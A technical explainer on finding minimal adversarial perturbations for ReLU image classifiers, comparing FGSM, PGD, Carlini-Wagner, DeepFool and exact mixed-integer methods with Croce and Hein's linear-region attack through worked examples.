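# Finding minimal adversarial perturbations with linear regions: the Croce and Hein attack of 2018 and its successors

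## The problem: the smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can alter that decision, and often a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, the change an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for finding such a change an attack.

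The size of the smallest successful perturbation measures how fragile a classifier is on a given picture. Researchers use it to compare networks and test proposed defences, and an inaccurate estimate can mislead them. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) retrained a network on adversarial examples and measured its robustness with two attacks. The less accurate attack exaggerated the benefit of the retraining and missed an early loss of robustness that the other attack revealed.

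Many classifiers consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which divide the input space into small regions and make the network linear within each one. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses this structure to attack such classifiers, and faster successors followed in 2019 and 2020. All of these attacks address the same optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision.

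### Stating the problem

Let $x$ be a picture with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, let $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ be its scores for $K$ classes, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{l \neq c} f_l(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first condition requires some rival class to score at least as high as class $c$. The margin, $f_c - f_l$, is the score of the original class minus the score of a rival $l$. It is positive for every rival at $x$ and zero for one of them at the solution, so $x+\delta$ lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel in its allowed range. Without it, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary might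 require a pixel value below that of black.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the size of the perturbation, which has three common measures. The $l_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, the $l_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For a four-pixel picture and $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$, these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. For an evenly spread change, $\delta = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first perturbation is smaller in $l_1$ but larger in the other two norms, so which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, conceded that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and kept to those already in use.

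### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

The first condition makes the problem hard. A ReLU returns $\max(0,t)$, so it passes a positive input through (the unit is on) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is off). If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a single affine function (a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant) on one polytope of inputs, and the condition is linear there. But a perturbation can switch units, and we don't know beforehand which ones are on at the nearest adversarial example.

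With $n$ ReLUs there can be $2^n$ combinations to consider. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose logic solver that treats each ReLU as an either/or choice may make a number of calls to its linear solver that grows exponentially with $n$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Finding the smallest perturbation is at least as hard as determining whether any perturbation up to size $\epsilon$ changes the decision, because comparing the minimum with $\epsilon$ answers that question. This is why the minimisation is usually described as NP-hard.

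That applies to the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ conceivable combinations of active and inactive units. The solver still proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the units during the search.

For larger networks, researchers instead use attacks, which are heuristics for the same problem. Any perturbation that an attack returns satisfies both conditions, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum, but the attack doesn't show how far the minimum lies below that bound. A failed attack proves nothing about the minimum, because a lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size works. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the attacks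 of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum.

### From distances to robust accuracy

Evaluations of defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to a given size. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each picture, so its results give robust accuracy for every size at once. In an invented example, such an attack returns $l_\infty$ distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.32 for five test pictures that the network initially classifies correctly.

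| Size limit | Pictures with a successful perturbation within the limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 | 0% |

Any other limit follows from the same five numbers. (A picture that the network gets wrong without any perturbation would enter with distance zero.)

A fixed-budget attack searches for any successful perturbation within a preset limit. At a limit of 0.10, it would at best succeed on the first two pictures and fail on the other three, which gives the 60% in the third row. The two successes would still count at larger limits, but the three failures don't show what would happen at 0.15 or 0.20. The run also wouldn't show that the first picture needed only 0.02, because such attacks often produce perturbations as large as the limit allows. Filling in the table therefore requires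 a separate run for each row. Minimum-norm attacks avoid these repeated runs, which Croce and Hein name as a clear advantage, though it is smaller when an evaluation concerns a single limit.

Both kinds of attack err by overestimating robustness. If the third picture's true minimum were 0.08 instead of 0.11, robust accuracy at 0.10 would be 40%, and the table would overstate it by one picture in five.

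### Gradient-sign steps: FGSM and PGD

Four earlier approaches to the problem recur throughout the literature on linear regions. All four assume white-box access, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters.

The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the network's training loss $L$ as linear around the picture. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low score, so an attacker wants to raise it. If each pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$, the best move under a linear loss is to push every pixel the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

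$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the $l_1$ norm of the gradient. A sum over thousands of pixels can be large even when each term is tiny, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples. The step is exact for logistic regression. For a deep network, the linear approximation is accurate only near $x$. Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used a step as large as $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the full pixel range, and one network still misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

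FGSM needs only one gradient computation, but Carlini and Wagner point out that it was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations. Shrinking $\epsilon$ until the attack only just succeeds gives the shortest distance along one fixed direction, and another direction may be shorter. On some datasets, FGSM's direction was so poor that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get every picture misclassified even with a very large $\epsilon$.

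Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted set. In the $l_\infty$ case it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on loss gradients would find significantly better maxima. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

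Even if the conjecture holds, it concerns how high the loss gets within a fixed limit, not the distance to the original image. PGD is a fixed-budget attack and does not favor shorter perturbations over longer ones. An evaluator can run it inside a binary search over $\epsilon$, but each trial value requires a complete run. PGD also needs a well-chosen $\alpha$ and informative gradients, and gradient masking can make the gradients uninformative.

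### The Carlini-Wagner penalty method

Carlini and Wagner put the size of the perturbation into the objective itself. For a chosen target class $t$, their $l_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\right),$$

where the constant $c$ (no relation to the class $c$ above) sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty $h$ is positive as long as another class outscores the target and zero once the target has caught up. A change of variables takes care of the box constraint: with $\delta = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1) - x$, every value of $w$ gives legal pixels. The attack then runs gradient descent on $w$,

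$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w\left(\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot h(x+\delta)\right),$$

with step size $\eta$, in practice through Adam, a variant that adapts the step as it goes.

If $c$ is too small, the objective is lower near the original picture than across the boundary, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the distance has almost no influence on the first steps, which quickly cross the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the right value in 20 rounds of 10,000 descent steps each, up to 200,000 steps for one picture and one target class. To find the smallest perturbation towards any class, an attacker has to repeat this search for every other class or accept a quicker version that is often less accurate. Carlini and Wagner also compared seven forms of the penalty, and the quality of the result differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst.

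The method uses a great deal of computation to find small perturbations. Because it runs gradient descent on a non-convex function, it can still settle in a local minimum, so its designers also suggested several random starting points.

### DeepFool: a jump to the linearised boundary

DeepFool applies a linear approximation to the margin instead of the loss, and so obtains an estimate of distance. Write $m(x) = f_c(x) - f_l(x)$ for the margin against rival $l$. If $m$ were exactly linear, the $l_2$ distance from $x$ to the boundary would be the margin divided by the length of its gradient, and the shortest route would run straight down the gradient. Each iteration takes that route in a single jump:

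$$x^{i+1} = x^i - \frac{m(x^i)}{\|\nabla m(x^i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x^i).$$

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of $(3,4)$, whose length is 5, the distance is $2/5 = 0.4$ and the jump is $(-0.24, -0.32)$. This brings the predicted margin to $2 - 0.72 - 1.28 = 0$. For the $l_\infty$ norm, we divide by the $l_1$ norm of the gradient instead, which is 7, so both pixels decrease by $2/7$, or about 0.29.

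When there are several rival classes, the algorithm computes this distance for each and moves towards the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the decision changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the input is clearly past the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that their attack usually needed fewer than three iterations. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the picture's $l_2$ length and took 1.1 seconds to compute on a laptop. FGSM took 0.18 seconds but needed a perturbation of 12%. An older penalty method, a forerunner of Carlini and Wagner's, took more than 50 seconds to reach 2.4%. The comparison with FGSM is a little unfair, since FGSM targets the $l_\infty$ norm and had to use one $\epsilon$ for the whole test set. The gap was smaller when measured in $l_\infty$, but FGSM's perturbation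 was still three times as large (0.024 against 0.008).

DeepFool does not pull its search back towards the original image. After the first step, it moves towards the decision boundary nearest to its current point, and it stops at the first crossing. Its designers called it greedy and did not claim that it always finds the smallest change.

### Exact solution by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input $z$ lies between known bounds $l < 0 < u$, its output $y = \max(z,0)$ is equivalent to

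$$y \ge z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$, and setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$. The solver explores a search tree instead of applying an update rule. At each node it explores, it fixes some of the on/off variables and solves a linear program. If the search finishes, the answer is the true minimum.

The difficulty depends on how many units are undecided. A unit needs no variable when the bounds show that it stays on or off for every permitted input. Tjeng and colleagues used this to handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but there they asked the fixed-budget question, with inputs confined to a small $l_\infty$ ball. On one MNIST network, the main solve took an average of 0.08 seconds per picture with a ball of radius 0.1, but 56 seconds when they computed the bounds over all legal pictures instead. A search for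 the minimum has no such ball to start from, unless the evaluator guesses one or runs a binary search over its size.

In 2018, Croce and Hein computed exact minimal $l_2$ perturbations for 50 pictures on two MNIST networks with only 50 and 65 hidden units. Their own implementation, which they acknowledged might be suboptimal, took more than 1,000 seconds per picture. They compared heuristic attacks with the exact minima. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% longer than the minimum on the smaller network and 14% longer on the larger, and about 60% longer in the worst cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were 3% and 7% longer on average, and 45% longer in the worst cases. On the smaller network, they were close to the minimum for about 70% of the pictures and significantly longer for the rest.

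## Solving the problem exactly inside one linear region

Most of the work in a mixed-integer program goes into deciding which ReLUs are on at the nearest adversarial example. If we fix every on/off variable beforehand, the remaining problem is convex, and standard solvers can find its exact minimum. The 2018 attack by Croce and Hein solves this convex problem many times, each time with a different on/off pattern.

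A network with two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0, z_1 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, z_2).$$

The original class $c$ has a constant score of 4. The only other class, $l$, has the score $4h_1 + h_2$, so the margin is $4 - h_2 - 4h_1$. At the input $x = (0,1)$, unit 1 is off, unit 2 outputs 1, and the margin is 3. The inputs can take any value, so there is no box constraint.

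### The affine form of a network

A fully connected ReLU network passes its input through $L$ hidden layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix $W^{(k)}$, adds a vector $b^{(k)}$ and applies the ReLUs:

$$u^{(k)} = W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad g^{(k)} = \max(0, u^{(k)}), \qquad g^{(0)} = x.$$

A final layer without ReLUs turns $g^{(L)}$ into the class scores.

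To find the affine function that holds around a point $y$, we run $y$ through the network and note which units are on. This record is the activation pattern of $y$. For each layer we write it along the diagonal of a matrix $\Sigma^{(k)}$, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. For any input with the same pattern, multiplying by $\Sigma^{(k)}$ has the same effect as applying the ReLUs. Each layer now only multiplies and adds, so we can merge the layers one after another. Starting from $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$, we compute

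$$V^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} \Sigma^{(k)} V^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} \Sigma^{(k)} a^{(k)} + b^{(k+1)}.$$

The last pair, $V^{(L+1)}$ and $a^{(L+1)}$, covers the whole network, so we call it $V$ and $a$. The scores are $Vz + a$ at every point $z$ that has the same pattern as $y$. The matrix $V$ has one row per class and one column per pixel.

In the example, the hidden units receive $-1$ and $1$ at $x$, so the mask keeps only unit 2:

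$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are 4 and $z_2$, and the margin is $4 - z_2$. The mask has removed the weight of 4 on unit 1, so $V$ does not show that increasing $z_1$ would eventually lower the margin much faster.

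Croce and Hein described $V$ and $a$ as available from a forward pass with slightly more work than usual, which understates the work for large inputs. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) put the work of computing the matrices explicitly at $d$ forward passes, which is 784 for an MNIST digit. The recursion carries a matrix with $d$ columns through the network, while an ordinary pass carries a single vector.

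### The polytope on which it holds

The affine form is correct until some unit switches. Unit $i$ of layer $k$ receives $V_i^{(k)} z + a_i^{(k)}$, and it keeps its state as long as this number keeps its sign. Let $\Delta^{(k)}$ be a diagonal matrix with $1$ for each unit that is on at $y$ and $-1$ for each unit that is off. The linear region of $y$ is then

$$Q(y) = \{ z \in \mathbb{R}^d : \Delta^{(k)} (V^{(k)} z + a^{(k)}) \ge 0, \; k = 1, \dots, L \}.$$

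This is one linear inequality per hidden unit, and the points that satisfy them all form a convex polytope. In the example, the inequalities are $-(z_1 - 1) \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$, so the region that contains $x$, its home region, consists of all points with $z_1 \le 1$ and $z_2 \ge 0$.

In a deeper network, the inequalities for a later layer use a formula that is correct only if the earlier units keep their states. The earlier layers' inequalities guarantee this, so the argument works layer by layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, in which two units in each layer are on and one is off. The units in the first layer receive $z_1$, $z_2$ and $-z_2$, so this pattern requires $z_1 > 0$ and $z_2 > 0$. The units in the second layer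 then receive $z_2 - z_1$, $z_2$ and 0, which adds the condition $z_2 > z_1$. The six inequalities reduce to $z_1 > 0$ and $z_2 > z_1$, and the network's output is $-z_1$ wherever both hold.

Such redundancy is common. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) proved that, for all but a negligible set of weight values, the regions of a fully connected network have at most $2d$ faces on average, whatever its width and depth. One of Croce and Hein's MNIST networks had 784 inputs and 5,120 hidden units, so its regions have at most 1,568 faces on average, and an average of at least 3,552 of the 5,120 inequalities are redundant. The saving may be smaller near real images, because Gaines and Bi also found that regions containing data points tend to have more neighbours. An attacker must also identify the redundant inequalities before dropping them.

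Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in common use. Some identify a region by its activation pattern, and others take the largest set on which the network is affine. The resulting regions can differ because neighbouring patterns sometimes produce the same affine function. One of their small networks has five full-dimensional regions by pattern but computes only three different affine functions. The definition by pattern is more convenient for an attack because it guarantees a convex polytope with known inequalities. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this and notes that the largest affine region around a point may extend further. If it does, the attacker solves two programs where one might have been enough, but the result is still correct.

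The inequalities allow equality, so neighbouring polytopes overlap along their shared faces. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the affine functions on both sides of a face agree there.

### One convex program per rival class

Suppose we have computed $V$, $a$ and $Q(y)$ for some point $y$, which need not lie in the same region as the picture $x$. For each rival class $l$, Croce and Hein solve

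$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle V_l - V_c,\, x+\delta \rangle + a_l - a_c \ge 0, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d \cap Q(y).$$

Here $V_l$ is row $l$ of $V$, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The inequality requires class $l$ to score at least as high as class $c$. There are $K-1$ such programs for $K$ classes (nine for MNIST), and the smallest of their solutions is the minimal adversarial perturbation within $Q(y)$.

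All the constraints are linear, so the norm determines the type of program. For $l_2$ we can minimise the squared length, which gives a convex quadratic program. For $l_\infty$ we introduce one extra variable $t$, require $-t \le \delta_i \le t$ for every pixel $i$, and minimise $t$. For $l_1$ we give each pixel its own bound $t_i$ and minimise the sum of the bounds. The $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ problems are both linear programs. The box constraint adds two more linear inequalities per pixel, which doesn't change the type of program. Since each program is convex, any local minimum is the global minimum within the region, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack has no such guarantee.

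The program for a rival class $l$ doesn't require $l$ to have the highest score. If a third class scores higher than both $l$ and $c$ at the solution, the decision has still changed. An attacker who wants a particular class $s$ needs a stricter program, and Croce, Rauber and Hein state one in which $s$ must score at least as high as each of the other $K-1$ classes.

Sometimes a formula replaces the solver. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give a short proof that the distance from $x$ to the hyperplane $\langle w, z \rangle + b = 0$ is

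$$\frac{|\langle w, x \rangle + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

To reach the hyperplane, $\delta$ must satisfy $\langle w, \delta \rangle = -(\langle w, x \rangle + b)$. By Hölder's inequality, $|\langle w, \delta \rangle| \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, so $\|\delta\|_p$ is at least $|\langle w, x \rangle + b| / \|w\|_q$, and some $\delta$ attains this bound. For $l_1$, the divisor is the $l_\infty$ norm of $w$. DeepFool uses the same formula for its $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ steps. The formula solves the region's program only if the nearest point on the hyperplane lies inside both the polytope and the box.

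### The example, region by region

Two hidden units give four combinations of on and off, and each of them occurs somewhere in the plane.

| Units on | Region | Margin in the region | Smallest $l_2$ change | Smallest $l_1$ change | Smallest $l_\infty$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 only (home region) | $z_1 \le 1,\; z_2 \ge 0$ | $4 - z_2$ | 3, at (0, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Both | $z_1 \ge 1,\; z_2 \ge 0$ | $8 - 4z_1 - z_2$ | $7/\sqrt{17} \approx 1.698$, at (1.647, 1.412) | 1.75 | 1.4 |
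| Unit 1 only | $z_1 \ge 1,\; z_2 \le 0$ | $8 - 4z_1$ | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, at (2, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | $z_1 \le 1,\; z_2 \le 0$ | 4 | none | none | none |

In the home region, the boundary is the line $z_2 = 4$, and the shortest path to it runs straight up from $(0,1)$ to $(0,4)$. DeepFool follows this path in its first step, crosses the boundary and stops. Even before the final 2% extension, its perturbation is 77% longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

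The shortest perturbation ends in the region where both units are on. The affine margin of that region, $8 - 4z_1 - z_2$, equals 7 at $x$, while the true margin there is 3, because $x$ lies outside the region and has unit 1 off. Despite the larger margin, the boundary is much closer, because the gradient has length $\sqrt{17}$, about four times its length in the region containing $x$. The nearest point on the boundary, $(1.647, 1.412)$, satisfies both of the region's inequalities, so the formula is enough.

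The formula fails in the region where only unit 1 is on. The boundary there is the line $z_1 = 2$, and its nearest point to $x$ is $(2,1)$, at distance 2. But unit 2 is on at that point, so it belongs to a different region. The quadratic program includes the constraint $z_2 \le 0$ and returns the corner $(2,0)$, at distance $\sqrt{5}$. This corner also belongs to the region where both units are on, and the program for that region returns a closer point further along the boundary.

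The $l_\infty$ column shows how a gradient-sign attack can miss a nearby adversarial example. The gradient of the margin at $x$ is $(0,-1)$, so FGSM changes only $z_2$ and needs a step of 3 to reach the boundary. The smallest adversarial perturbation has size 1.4, changes both coordinates and ends at $(1.4, 2.4)$. At a size limit of 2, FGSM fails and the input looks robust. PGD also fails at this limit if it starts from $x$, because the gradient is the same all along its path. With a uniformly random start within the limit, PGD succeeds when the starting point has $z_1 > 1$, which happens a quarter of the time.

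An attacker can sometimes tell from the home region alone that no other region contains a better answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein show that this happens when the decision boundary of the home region's affine function is no farther from $x$ than the nearest face of the polytope. They also obtain lower bounds from the same distances. In the example, the nearest face is 1 away and the boundary is 3 away, so the test fails. For the input $(0, 3.5)$, the nearest face is still 1 away but the boundary is only 0.5 away, so 0.5 is the true minimum. The test rarely succeeds on networks with ordinary training, because their regions are small.

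### Regions without a solution

The program has no feasible point if the decision boundary doesn't pass through the region. In the example, the margin is 4 everywhere in the region where neither unit is on, so no input there changes the decision. A region whose margin varies can also lack a solution if the margin reaches zero only outside the polytope. The box constraint makes this more likely. If the example's inputs had to stay between 0 and 3, the home region would have no solution, because the decision boundary there lies at $z_2 = 4$, but the minimum in the region where both units are on would still be available.

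Croce and Hein note that the programs for a region usually yield an adversarial example for at least one rival class. When they don't, the attacker can try another region, even if the gradient provides no direction to follow. For example, at the input $(0,-1)$, both units are off and the gradient of the margin is zero, so DeepFool's formula divides by zero. The program for the region where only unit 1 is on still finds the nearest adversarial example, $(2,-1)$, at distance 2.

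### Why not solve every region?

The linear regions together cover the whole input space, so the input produced by the minimal adversarial perturbation lies in at least one of them. Solving the program for that region gives this perturbation or another of the same size. No program can give a smaller one, because every solution also satisfies the conditions of the original problem. Solving the programs for all regions and keeping the smallest result would therefore give the exact answer. In the example, this takes four programs, and the minimal perturbation has an $l_2$ norm of 1.698.

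The number of regions makes this impracticable for image classifiers. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a classical result for a single hidden layer. With $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{d} \binom{n}{s}.$$

In the plane, two units give at most $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ patterns, and eight units give at most 37, far fewer than the $2^8 = 256$ conceivable ones. But when there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals $2^n$, and image classifiers have many inputs.

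Depth can also multiply the number of regions. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer whose output zigzags. Each added layer repeats the zigzag within every existing segment, so $L$ layers produce $4^L$ segments. Ten layers, with 40 units in total, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into more than a million segments.

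The smaller of the MNIST networks on which Croce and Hein computed exact minima had a single layer of 50 units, which allows up to $2^{50}$ regions, about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. At a millisecond per region, checking that many would take about 36,000 years. Mixed-integer programming could handle the same network because it can rule out large groups of activation patterns without checking each one. A region-by-region search can also skip some regions: once it has found a perturbation of length 1.698, it can ignore any region that lies entirely farther away than that. In a network with thousands of units, too many regions still remain.

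Complete enumeration works when the input has few dimensions or the question concerns a small part of the input space. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verification method that visits every polytope in a chosen area and solves a subproblem in each. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) enumerate regions in parallel to prove that control systems are stable. One of their example networks, with two inputs and eight hidden units, has 16 regions. They report enumeration more than 150 times faster than competing tools. The speedup helps with such systems but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

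Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the linear regions exactly is #P-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Serra and colleagues obtained exact counts for MNIST networks, but only for networks with 22 hidden units. Finding the nearest adversarial example doesn't require a count, so the hardness of counting doesn't by itself show that the minimisation is hard.

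A search of only some regions still produces valid adversarial examples, so Croce and Hein checked a limited number of randomly chosen regions.

### Convolution, skip connections and pooling

The 2018 attack handled fully connected networks only. In 2019, Croce, Rauber and Hein extended the construction to the layers that most image classifiers used at the time. Many of these layers are affine already, so they contribute a matrix to the product but no inequality to the polytope:

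- A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix in which the same few weights recur and most entries are zero.
- A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. If the two outputs have affine forms $V'z + a'$ and $V''z + a''$, their sum has the form $(V' + V'')z + (a' + a'')$.
- Batch normalisation rescales values by their mean and variance. At inference the network uses stored values for both, so the operation multiplies by one constant and adds another. During training it depends on the other pictures in the batch, and the construction doesn't apply.
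- Average pooling replaces a group of values with their mean, so its matrix has entries of $1/4$ for a group of four.

Max-pooling passes on the largest value in a group, so it creates new boundaries. Suppose a group has four values and the second is the largest at $y$. The layer acts on this group like multiplication by the row $(0,1,0,0)$ as long as the second value is at least as large as each of the others, which gives three inequalities. Inside the region, each value is an affine function of the input, so these inequalities are linear too. The record that identifies a region must include the position of each maximum as well as the state of each ReLU.

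A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, as an ordinary ReLU does. The mask therefore contains that slope in place of 0, and the inequalities stay the same.

*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) presents an algorithm that constructs a region from a chosen on/off pattern instead of an input point. Many patterns match no input. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three units matches no input. When an attacker starts from a point, the region always contains at least that point.

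This approach requires a piecewise affine network. Smooth activations such as tanh have no linear regions. Attention layers also have none, because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input.

### Is the attack gradient-free?

The attack relies on gradients throughout, although Croce and Hein call it gradient-free. Inside a region the score of class $l$ is $\langle V_l, z \rangle + a_l$, so the row $V_l$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the input. Croce, Rauber and Hein state that the matrices $V^{(k)}$ are Jacobians, the matrices of all first derivatives of a layer's output. They compute products with these matrices using the forward and backward passes of automatic differentiation. The attack therefore needs white-box access, whereas many attacks described as gradient-free only observe a network's outputs.

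The attack is called "gradient-free" because it doesn't follow the network's gradients step by step, although it does use them. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack repeatedly step down or up a function of the network's output, and their results depend on the step size. The region program instead uses the gradients as coefficients in a constraint that is exact throughout the polytope. Croce, Rauber and Hein say the practical benefit is that there is no step size to tune. Their solver for large networks uses a form of gradient descent, but applies it to the convex program rather than the network's loss.

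The difference matters when a network has misleading loss gradients. Suppose we multiply both scores in the example by 100. The decisions stay the same, but the margin at $x$ rises from 3 to 300. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then contains a factor of about $e^{-300}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM and PGD on that loss have no direction to follow. In the region program, the factor of 100 multiplies both sides of the decision inequality and cancels, so every distance in the table stays the same.

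Croce and Hein therefore expected their attack to be less vulnerable to defences that interfere with gradients. The scaling example supports this in comparison with attacks on the loss, but scaling doesn't affect DeepFool either, because DeepFool divides the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. The region program does have an advantage over DeepFool where the margin's gradient is correct but uninformative, as at $(0,1)$, because an attacker can solve the program in a region that the gradient at the input doesn't point to.

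## The 2018 attack: searching regions at random

Croce and Hein named their 2018 attack rLR-QP. With their experimental settings, it checks at most 1,531 linear regions per picture, although a network with only 50 hidden units can have about $10^{15}$. Its success therefore depends on which regions it checks, and it chooses all but one of them by drawing random points.

### The trouble with neighbouring regions

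A more orderly search would follow the decision boundary. An attacker would solve the program for one region, cross the polytope face that contains the solution, and solve the program for the region on the other side. This works in the two-unit example if the search starts at $(2,0)$, the solution for the region where only unit 1 is on, because the region across the face $z_2 = 0$ contains the overall minimum.

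With hundreds of pixels, the solution usually lies on several faces. For example, if a point is outside a cube's range in $k$ coordinates, the nearest point of the cube has those $k$ coordinates at their limits, so it lies on $k$ faces. Linear regions are small, so a picture some distance from one is likely to be out of range in many directions.

Each of these faces belongs to a ReLU whose input is exactly zero at the solution, and which could be on or off in a neighbouring region. With $k$ such ReLUs, up to $2^k$ regions meet at the solution. One ReLU gives a single neighbour, but 11 give up to 2,047, which is more than the attack's entire budget, and 20 can give more than a million. Croce and Hein concluded that checking every neighbour was infeasible.

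A search that checks every neighbouring region can still miss the minimal perturbation. In the example, the home region's solution, $(0,4)$, lies on no face of that region, so there is no neighbour to move to. Along the decision boundary, the distance to $x = (0,1)$ first rises from 3 to about 3.16 at $(1,4)$, where the boundary enters the region with both units on. It then falls to the minimum of 1.698. A search that accepts only small improving steps therefore stays at $(0,4)$.

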